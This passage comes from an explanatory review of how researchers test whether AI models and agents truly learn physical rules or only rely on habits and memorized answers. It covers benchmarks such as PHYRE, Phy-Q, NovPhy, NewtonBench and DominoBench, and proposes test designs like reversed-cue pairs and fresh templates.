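Xu, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *ICPRL*, then trained small versions of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, on only two of these environments, PHYRE and I-PHYRE. One copy learned to propose actions after looking at its earlier failures, and another learned to predict whether a proposed action would succeed. They tested the models on the other four environments without further training, using a search procedure that chose among the proposals based on the predictions.

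Holding out a whole game changes much more than holding out a template, because the appearance, the controls and the goal are all new. There is also no guarantee of coverage, since nothing in PHYRE teaches an agent how to put spin on a billiard ball. The table compares the 7-billion-parameter model before training with the full system, and both with random actions and the best of the larger models that Xu and colleagues didn't train:

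| Game | Random actions | 7B model before training | Full system after training | Best larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooltool, within 15 attempts | 48.0% | 26.5% | 71.0% | 68.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Angry Birds | 17.7% | 20.6% | 47.1% | 35.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3) |
| Cut the Rope | 11.4% | 9.1% | 21.2% | 26.1% (Claude 4.0 Opus) |
| Kinetix | 21.4% | 13.5% | 19.0% | 26.9% (o3) |

The system improved on the base model in all four games, but in Kinetix it still did worse than random actions. Xu and colleagues emphasize that its 71% on Pooltool is more than double o3's score, but o3 scored only 26%, far below the random agent's 48%, so beating it means little. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 68% is a better comparison. DeepPHY has 100 Pooltool tasks, which gives a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the system's three-point lead over Gemini could easily be chance.

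The first-attempt results make it seem even less likely that the Pooltool gain came from learning physics. An agent that had learned how billiard balls move should succeed more often on its first attempt. Before training, the 7B model succeeded on its first attempt 23.5% of the time and gained only three percentage points over the next 14 attempts. After training, it never succeeded on the first attempt but reached 71% by the fifteenth.

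More likely, the model learned to try something different after a failure. Pooltool offers only three speeds and nine places to strike the cue ball, or 27 possible shots, so an agent that keeps varying its shot can try more than half of them. The untrained model seems to have been bad at varying its attempts in I-PHYRE too, where its success rate was 32.4% after one attempt and still 32.4% after ten. The 3B model scored 50% on Pooltool before training, about the same as random play, and the full system built from it reached only 57%.

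Angry Birds is better evidence of transfer. The score rose from 7 of the 34 levels (21%) to 16 (47%), well above both random shooting and the best larger model. Training on PHYRE alone, without the prediction model, reached 41%, while training on I-PHYRE alone reached only 24%. The 7B model may have learned something from placing balls in PHYRE that also helps in aiming birds. It may also have learned more general habits, and training a control model on puzzles without physics would help separate these two explanations.

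Xu and colleagues also trained some models on only one of the two training games, which provides a further check. After reinforcement learning on PHYRE alone, the 7B model solved 29% of the I-PHYRE games within ten attempts. After training on I-PHYRE alone, it solved 8% of the PHYRE tasks. Both results were slightly lower than before training. Both games are two-dimensional worlds with falling balls and blocks, so a model that had learned their shared physics from one should have improved at the other. But PHYRE requires a single placement and I-PHYRE a timed sequence of actions, and practising one format may have made the model worse at the other.

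On PHYRE itself, training raised the 7B model's success rate within ten attempts from 10% to 46%, but it is unclear whether any of the test templates were unseen. Xu and colleagues write only that they tested on a "held-out test split", which could be either within-template or cross-template. If the test tasks came from the training templates, the gain shows only local generalization. The 46% score isn't enough to tell which split they used, since it lies between the original DQN's results on unseen and familiar templates. Reporting the model's score on each of PHYRE's two standard splits would resolve the ambiguity.

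### Near-perfect scores that don't transfer

Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, found much less transfer in a simpler experiment with no retries. They trained Qwen3-VL, a newer model from the same family, on pictures of small block towers. In one task, the model had to state how far to move a displaced top block to centre it on the tower. In another, the block was on the floor beside the tower, and the model again had to state how far to move it sideways. In a third, it had to judge whether a tower was stable.

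After training on the top-block task, the model scored essentially 20 out of 20 on new pictures of the same kind. On the floor-block task, which differs mainly in how far the block has to move, it scored slightly below zero. When it judged stability, which depends on the same distance it had learned to estimate, it was right 62% to 79% of the time, depending on the training method. Models trained directly on stability were right 94% to 97% of the time. It made little difference whether the model learned by trial and error or from examples of correct answers.

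The base model already had much of the information it needed. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues could predict a tower's stability from the model's internal activations far more accurately than the model's own answers did. Training on a task can therefore improve a pretrained model's score by teaching it to use information it already has. The accurate predictions from activations are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem, though, because a few pixels are enough to tell whether these towers are stable.

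A pass rate may also miss some of what the model learned. After training on moving the top block, an older Qwen model needed fewer training steps than a fresh copy to learn to judge stability. Researchers could also measure learning speed on held-out templates. If a model trained on bouncing templates 6.1 to 6.3 needs 50 practice tasks to master 6.4 and the base model needs 500, the earlier training taught it something useful, even if both fail 6.4 at first. Comparing it with a copy trained on rolling would again show how much of the improvement is specific to bouncing.

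### Separating perception from reasoning

A vision-language model may fail a puzzle because it misreads the picture or because it can't work out what to do. Giving it the same puzzle as text can help show which. *Knowing Is Not Seeing. Limits of Physical Problem Solving in VLMs* (ICLR 2026) reports such an experiment on 28 levels from a game that psychologists designed to test people. People passed 61% of the levels on average within four attempts. The best model without access to the game state in code solved 9 levels (32%). Gemini 3 Pro solved 23 (82%) when it received the state as structured text.

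The physics, the goals and the number of attempts stayed the same, so a general lack of physical reasoning can't explain why the models failed to solve the levels from pictures. A researcher who tested only with pictures might have concluded that the models couldn't reason about the physics, even though at least one of them planned well when given the position of every object.

But the text that replaced the picture described the scene in a form that a model can calculate with directly, whereas people had to judge distances by eye. Gemini's lead over people therefore doesn't mean it has better physical intuition. If the level files were in its pretraining data, text in a similar format might also have helped it recall them.

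DominoBench points to a different bottleneck. Ferrara gave three Claude 5.5 models the exact coordinates of every object as text, and they were right about the deciding person 60% to 64% of the time, compared with 57% to 59% from pictures. Misreading the picture can explain only a small part of their errors. Ferrara then went back to the pictures and added hints:

| Help given with the picture | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
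|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 58% | 57% |
| A pointer to the step that decides the outcome | 65% | 73% | 59% |
| The calculation for that step, with the quantities it needs | 91% | 86% | 82% |

The models could usually carry out the calculation when given it, but they didn't come up with it themselves. The last hint included some quantities that can't be read from a still picture, such as the ball's speed when it reaches a ledge, so it supplied missing information as well as a method. Ferrara didn't measure how well the models could estimate these quantities on their own.

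The two studies are compatible. They tested different models, and each DominoBench scene is designed to be close to a tipping point, where a rough prediction isn't enough. In a puzzle with several attempts and a wider margin for error, knowing where the objects are may be the main difficulty. *PhysVista* (2026) also found a gap between the two abilities, with GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 ranking third and fourth at perceiving the state of a scene but much lower at reasoning about how it would change.

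The drawing style also matters, at least for models that answer by generating a video. *Visual prompt engineering for video models* (2026) describes a test in which a ball rolls down ramps towards one of three buckets. Google's Veo 3.1 predicted the right bucket 41% of the time from the original sketches and 59% when the same scenes looked like photographs, although the ball's path was the same in both. A model that fails on PHYRE's plain coloured shapes might do better if the same puzzle looked more realistic.

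Phy-Q's game can supply either a screenshot or a symbolic map of the objects, so researchers could compare a model's pass rates on held-out templates with each type of input. They could then state the scenario's rule in the instructions and test the model again. If the pass rate rises sharply, the model could apply the rule but hadn't worked out that it was needed.

### Private and fresh templates

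The bucket test also shows that a high score on a public benchmark can mean little. Anyone can download its 100 drawings. The best vision-language models scored below 50% in April 2025, and about a year later Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96%. According to *Visual prompt engineering for video models*, accuracy fell to 3–4% when the buckets were upside down, because the model still predicted that the ball would land inside one.

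Memorized answers could produce this pattern, but so could a shortcut such as following the last ramp to the nearest bucket. The wording may also matter, since asking which bucket a ball will fall into implies that it will fall into one. A new set of ordinary puzzles, with the buckets the right way up, would be a better test of memorization, because a model that had memorized the 100 answers would do badly on it, while one that followed the ramps would still do well.

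Researchers can prevent exposure by keeping their test templates private. The main drawback is that nobody else can check them. We can see the near-duplicates and accidental cues in Phy-Q only because Xue and colleagues published their templates, and a private set could have the same faults. The designers also have to run every test themselves. If the model runs on its developer's servers, each test sends the puzzles to that developer, so the set may not stay private for long.

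Evaluators can also draw new templates after a model's pretraining has ended, but this takes a lot of manual work. At the earlier estimate of about eight test templates per scenario, Phy-Q's 15 scenarios would need about 120 new templates, more than the benchmark now contains. Once those templates are public, the next generation of models may train on them.

Generating puzzles automatically takes much less work. Ferrara produced the main DominoBench set in about 10.7 hours on one machine, using at most 150 processor-hours. The program is public and can produce new scenes at any time. It still needed human oversight. Ferrara had to remove 73 of the original 500 pairs because a human figure died without anything visibly touching it.

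New scenes from a public generator stop a model from repeating memorized answers, but they aren't necessarily new templates. Every DominoBench scene combines some of the same seven mechanisms. If a developer trained a model on millions of these scenes, a test on new ones would be much like a within-template test. To test generalization to new templates, someone would have to add a mechanism that the public generator doesn't contain.

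Running the tests can be expensive too. Chen and colleagues allowed each attempt in Embodied Playground up to 30 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and GPT-6-Astra made 736 scored attempts. At that cost, researchers may be able to afford only a few tasks from each template, but they lose little because extra tasks from the same template add little information.

Fresh templates are most informative when the model is also tested on the old ones. Suppose a model passes 60% of the tasks in the public bouncing templates and 35% of those in a new set, while people find the two sets equally hard. The model has probably either seen the public templates or learned a strategy that happens to work on them. Without the human results, the lower score might just mean that the new templates are harder. After the test, researchers could publish the new set so that others can check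 it for faults, and draw another set for the next models.

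## Other tests that separate a rule from a heuristic

New templates, public or private, change a puzzle's layout but not its physics. An agent can pass them with a habit that happens to suit the new layouts, or fail them because it aims badly even though it knows the rule. Researchers can learn more by changing the physics, reversing a familiar cue, giving a trained model a different problem, or disturbing a scene while its objects are moving.

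### Changing the physics

In *NovPhy*, Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) applied eight changes to each of five Phy-Q scenarios (single force, multiple forces, rolling, falling and sliding). Some changes are visible at once, such as moving the slingshot to the right. Others, such as making round wooden objects magnetic, only show when something moves. They drew one template for each of the 40 combinations and made sure that no solution avoids the change, as was possible with the upside-down trap tube.

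Each changed template has a normal partner with a different solution. The learning agents trained on the normal template, then played up to 40 more normal tasks followed by 40 changed ones. Forty-seven people played shorter sequences with four changed tasks. The table gives pass rates for the second half of the changed tasks, averaged over the five scenarios:

| Change | People | DQN, no further learning | DQN with an adaptation module | Trial-and-error agent |
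|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pig or block has a new colour | 95% | 65% | 79% | 61% |
| A fan blows objects to the right | 85% | 6% | 73% | 11% |
| Round wooden objects are magnetic | 69% | 10% | 75% | 33% |
| The slingshot is on the right | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gravity points upwards | 92% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

The plain DQN did much better with a new colour, which doesn't affect the physics, than with a fan or magnets. An agent that repeats old release angles would show this pattern, but so would one that had learned ordinary physics perfectly and couldn't learn anything more, because it couldn't allow for the fan.

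Letting the agent adapt solves that problem, but a good pass rate late in the sequence may then show only that the agent has found a new habit. The trial-and-error agent tries combinations of object, flight path and delay until one passes a level, then repeats that combination until it stops working. It passed a third of the magnetic tasks this way, though it has no knowledge of physics.

The zeros in the last two rows are also hard to interpret. Gamage and colleagues explain that the adapting agents relied on the game's trajectory planner, which assumes normal gravity and a slingshot on the left. These agents may have chosen the right target but been unable to hit it.

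*NovPhy*'s templates would allow a better test. The same fan appears in all five scenarios, so an agent could adapt to it in the rolling tasks and then face it in the sliding tasks. Knowing that the fan pushes objects to the right would help there, but a habit learned from one rolling layout probably wouldn't. In the published test, agents can't carry over what they learn because they return to their original state after each sequence.

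### Laws that recall gets wrong

A pretrained model may know the textbook laws by heart. Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, made that knowledge insufficient by altering 12 physical laws. They write each law as a tree of mathematical operations, then change an operator or a number. In one altered law, gravity weakens with distance to the power of 1.5 instead of 2:

F = G′*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*^1.5

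Doubling the distance cuts the force to 25% of its original value under the real law, but only to about 35% under the altered law. A model can detect this difference by measuring the force at both distances, but fails if it recites the textbook formula.

The 12 laws produced 108 altered versions. Each version appears in three settings, ranging from direct measurement to a system in which other equations obscure the law's output, which makes 324 tasks. The model may run up to ten rounds of experiments before it submits a formula. The formula must have the right form, but its constants don't have to be correct.

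OpenAI's GPT-5 did best of the 11 models tested in 2025. It found 76% of the laws overall, but only 40% when the most heavily altered laws were in the most complex systems. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer but smaller models. With extra software to track hypotheses and evidence, the best reached 72% overall, but none exceeded 18% in the hardest setting. In about 16% of its attempts without that software, one of the models kept a hypothesis despite identifying evidence against it.

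A correct answer in *NewtonBench* rules out plain recall of the textbook law. But the model may have fitted a curve to its measurements without being able to use the result to plan an action. The task also tells the model which quantities to vary. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) argues that interactive physics benchmarks leave the conceptual part of discovery largely untested by supplying the relevant variables.

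In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 12 models in simulated rooms with balls and boxes and told them to explore, without mentioning that any law had changed. Fourteen rooms had one altered law each, and one had ordinary physics. A model's report counted as a discovery only if it stated the law correctly and supported it with experiments.

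GPT-6-Astra succeeded in 17% of its runs, and the other 11 models in none. Telling it that laws might have changed and giving it a clue for each room raised this to 29%. Its conclusions nearly always had experimental support, but they often covered only part of the law. Claude Opus 5 identified the law in 17% of runs but never supported its whole report with experiments. The ordinary room was a useful control, since Yang and colleagues rejected 36% of the reports about it for inventing a new law or explaining normal physics without enough evidence.

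Researchers could run a similar test with Phy-Q's existing templates by changing the angle at which birds rebound, letting a model fire practice shots at a bare wall, and then giving it templates 6.4 to 6.6. Remembered solutions would no longer work, but the bouncing rule still would. They would have to change the game's code and check that the tasks remained solvable, but they wouldn't need to draw new templates.

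### Pairs that reverse a cue

A simpler method keeps the physics and swaps two objects so that an old habit fails, as the monkey's did when researchers moved the trap away from the middle of the tube. For example, a set of rolling puzzles could put a round block on a high shelf and a square block on a low one, with both shelves leading to a ramp that has a pig at the bottom. When the bird hits the round block, it rolls down to the pig, but the square one slides a little and stops. An agent trained on these puzzles could learn to hit the block that can roll, or just to hit the higher block.

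To find out which, researchers make two versions of each test puzzle. In version A, the round block is on the high shelf, as in training. In version B, the blocks have changed places and nothing else is different. These are the pass rates we would expect from four imaginary agents:

| Agent | Version A | Version B | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the block that can roll, never misses | 100% | 100% | 100% |
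| Chooses the block that can roll, misses 30% of shots | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| Chooses the higher block, never misses | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Chooses either block at random, never misses | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The last two agents would both average 50% across all the tasks, although one follows a habit and the other guesses. Scoring each version separately distinguishes them.

The pair also helps distinguish a missing rule from poor aim. Poor aim should lower the pass rate in both versions, whereas the habit lowers it only in B. This assumes the two shelves are equally easy to hit, which researchers can check by leaving a round block alone on the low shelf. If the agent hits it there but chooses the square block in version B, poor aim doesn't explain the failure.

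An agent that passes both versions may still have learned only to hit round things. A second pair of versions could use two round blocks and a small step that stops one of them from rolling, with the step on a different shelf in each version. A habit of hitting round things wouldn't help the agent choose between the blocks. Each pair can rule out only the habit it targets, so researchers have to think of the habit first.

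GPT-6-Astra devised its own test of this kind in one of the rooms that Yang and colleagues built. A red ball and a blue ball had changed colour when they collided, and changed back when they collided again. Either the balls were exchanging colours, or each was flipping between red and blue. Another red–blue collision would have looked the same either way, so the model made two red balls collide. They would turn blue if they flipped but stay red if they exchanged colours. Both stayed red, which ruled out flipping.

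These pairs would be the easiest test in this section to add to Phy-Q. Researchers could use its level editor to swap two blocks in an existing task, then check that the new version is solvable. The shape-difference and relative-height scenarios are good places to start, since an agent could solve their training templates with a fixed order of preference or a habit of aiming at the tallest block.

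### What a model carries over to a new problem

A rule should also help with problems other than the one used in training. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with planetary orbits. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict each planet's next position, even in solar systems it hadn't seen, with an *R*² above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect).

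Newton's law of gravity explains these orbits, but a model can also continue an orbit by extending its shape. To test which the transformer had learned, Vafa and colleagues trained it on a small amount of data for a new task, predicting the force on each planet. With so little data, a model's predictions depend heavily on what it learned before, so a model that had learned Newton's law should need few examples to get the forces right.

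The model predicted forces poorly. The researchers then trained it on force strengths from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none close to Newton's. Three didn't even include the planet's distance from its sun. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time, so the task could be learned from the right information.

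The five formulas are evidence that the model used five different laws, but weaker evidence than they seem. A search for a formula will return one even if the model's predictions follow no simple law, and that formula may vary from sample to sample. The poor force predictions are a firmer result.

Vafa and colleagues also measured carry-over in the board game Othello, where different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. They repeatedly trained a model on small invented tasks whose answers depended only on the board, and calculated two probabilities:

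- that the model gives the same answer for two sequences that lead to the same board
- that it gives different answers for two sequences that lead to different boards

Both scores should be close to 1 for a model that relies on the state of the board. A transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 and 0.62, while an untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained models tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves, because training only required them to predict those moves. A puzzle agent could similarly treat two scenes as alike because the same shot solves both, even if their physics differs.

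The orbit result depends partly on how the model received its data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that the original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and began with no information about which bins were neighbours. It never fully learned which ones were, and without accurate positions it could hardly work out distances or forces.

They trained transformers on continuous coordinates instead, with some noise to make them more robust, and varied how many past positions the model could see. They then tried to read physical quantities from its internal activations:

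| Past positions available | Force (*R*²) | Shape of the orbit (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

When given a long history, the model seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, much as Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them. Fitting an ellipse predicted later positions better than the force-based approach did, so choosing models by prediction score would have favoured the model that reflected less of Newton's law. But researchers may be able to read a quantity from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it. Retraining the model on forces tests more directly whether it uses them.

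If the model did well on a new problem after brief retraining, that would rule out a habit that works only on the original problem. Poor performance is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned something useful that brief retraining doesn't bring out.

Without making new templates, researchers could take the network from an agent trained on bouncing templates 6.1 to 6.3 and retrain it on a few scenes to predict which way a bird will leave a surface. The game can supply the correct answers. If the network learned this no faster than one trained on rolling templates, the agent probably learned little about bounces from its original training.

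### Disturbing a moving scene

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, tested whether six existing video models could generate the motion of an object, such as a lamp, hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. They trained the models on 5,206 simulated videos. Each model received a picture of the scene and the ceiling's movements, and had to generate the object's motion. The training rewarded matching the videos and included no equations of motion.

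In one test, the shaking in a video was halved, replaced or stopped after six seconds. The first six seconds were identical to those of the original video, so a model that just continued a familiar motion would get the rest wrong. Wan, the best model overall, followed 60 of 63 such changes accurately. Four others followed between 53 and 63, and the weakest, SANA, followed 27.

The researchers also looked for specific laws. All six models reproduced resonance, the strong swing that occurs when the shaking matches the object's natural rhythm. Five kept the object on the circular arc that a rigid rod requires. The same five reproduced a subtler effect, which is that wide swings take longer than narrow ones. For a swing that reaches an angle θ, in radians, the period is approximately

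*T* = *T*₀(1 + θ²/16)

where *T*₀ is the period of a very small swing. With the higher-order terms included, a 60-degree swing takes 7.1% longer than a 10-degree one. This effect contributed less than 1% of the squared movement in the training videos, so a model could have ignored it and still scored well.

The five models showed the effect reliably only when given two seconds of real motion. When given just a picture of a lamp held at 60 degrees and about to be released, only Wan usually got it right. Another model, Hunyuan, generated videos in which the lamp hung motionless in mid-air, but it continued the swing correctly after two seconds of real motion. Li and colleagues conclude that "a wrong video need not mean a missing law", because the model may have misjudged the starting position or speed.

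They checked that the models weren't just copying the rhythm of those two seconds. When they substituted a swing whose period didn't depend on its width, the effect shrank only slightly and mostly recovered within six seconds.

Another check put two cues in conflict, as the swapped blocks do. During training, the models received the pendulum's length both as a number and in the picture, and the two always agreed. The researchers then changed only the number, by enough to alter the correct period by 17%. The natural period implied by Wan's motion changed by a median of only 0.3%, so Wan was using the length shown in the picture.

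These tests make it unlikely that the models were replaying training videos. Wan also gave sensible periods for pendulums longer and shorter than any in training, which simple case-based generalization wouldn't explain. But the models had been trained on thousands of videos of hanging objects and were tested only on prediction. The results don't show that they could use the same laws to choose an action or recognize them in a different kind of scene.

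Researchers could run a similar test on the agents that predict motion in PHYRE. They would pause a scene, nudge one ball and compare the predictions with and without the nudge. If the nudge moves the ball 40 pixels farther in the simulator and the two predictions differ by 30, the predictor has captured most of the effect. If the predictions don't differ, it has captured none of it. Researchers could also start some predictions from a single picture and others from two seconds of real motion. This would help show whether errors on unseen templates come from misjudging the scene or from mispredicting how objects move. These tests wouldn't work on an agent like PHYRE's DQN, which only rates ball placements and doesn't predict motion.

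The test should include collisions. When Li and colleagues trained Wan on a block that rocks on the floor, Wan timed the start of the rocking correctly. But in its predictions, the block lost only about a third as much speed as it should have each time it hit the floor. A predictor with that weakness could do well on smooth motion and still fail at PHYRE and Angry Birds, where most solutions depend on one object hitting another.
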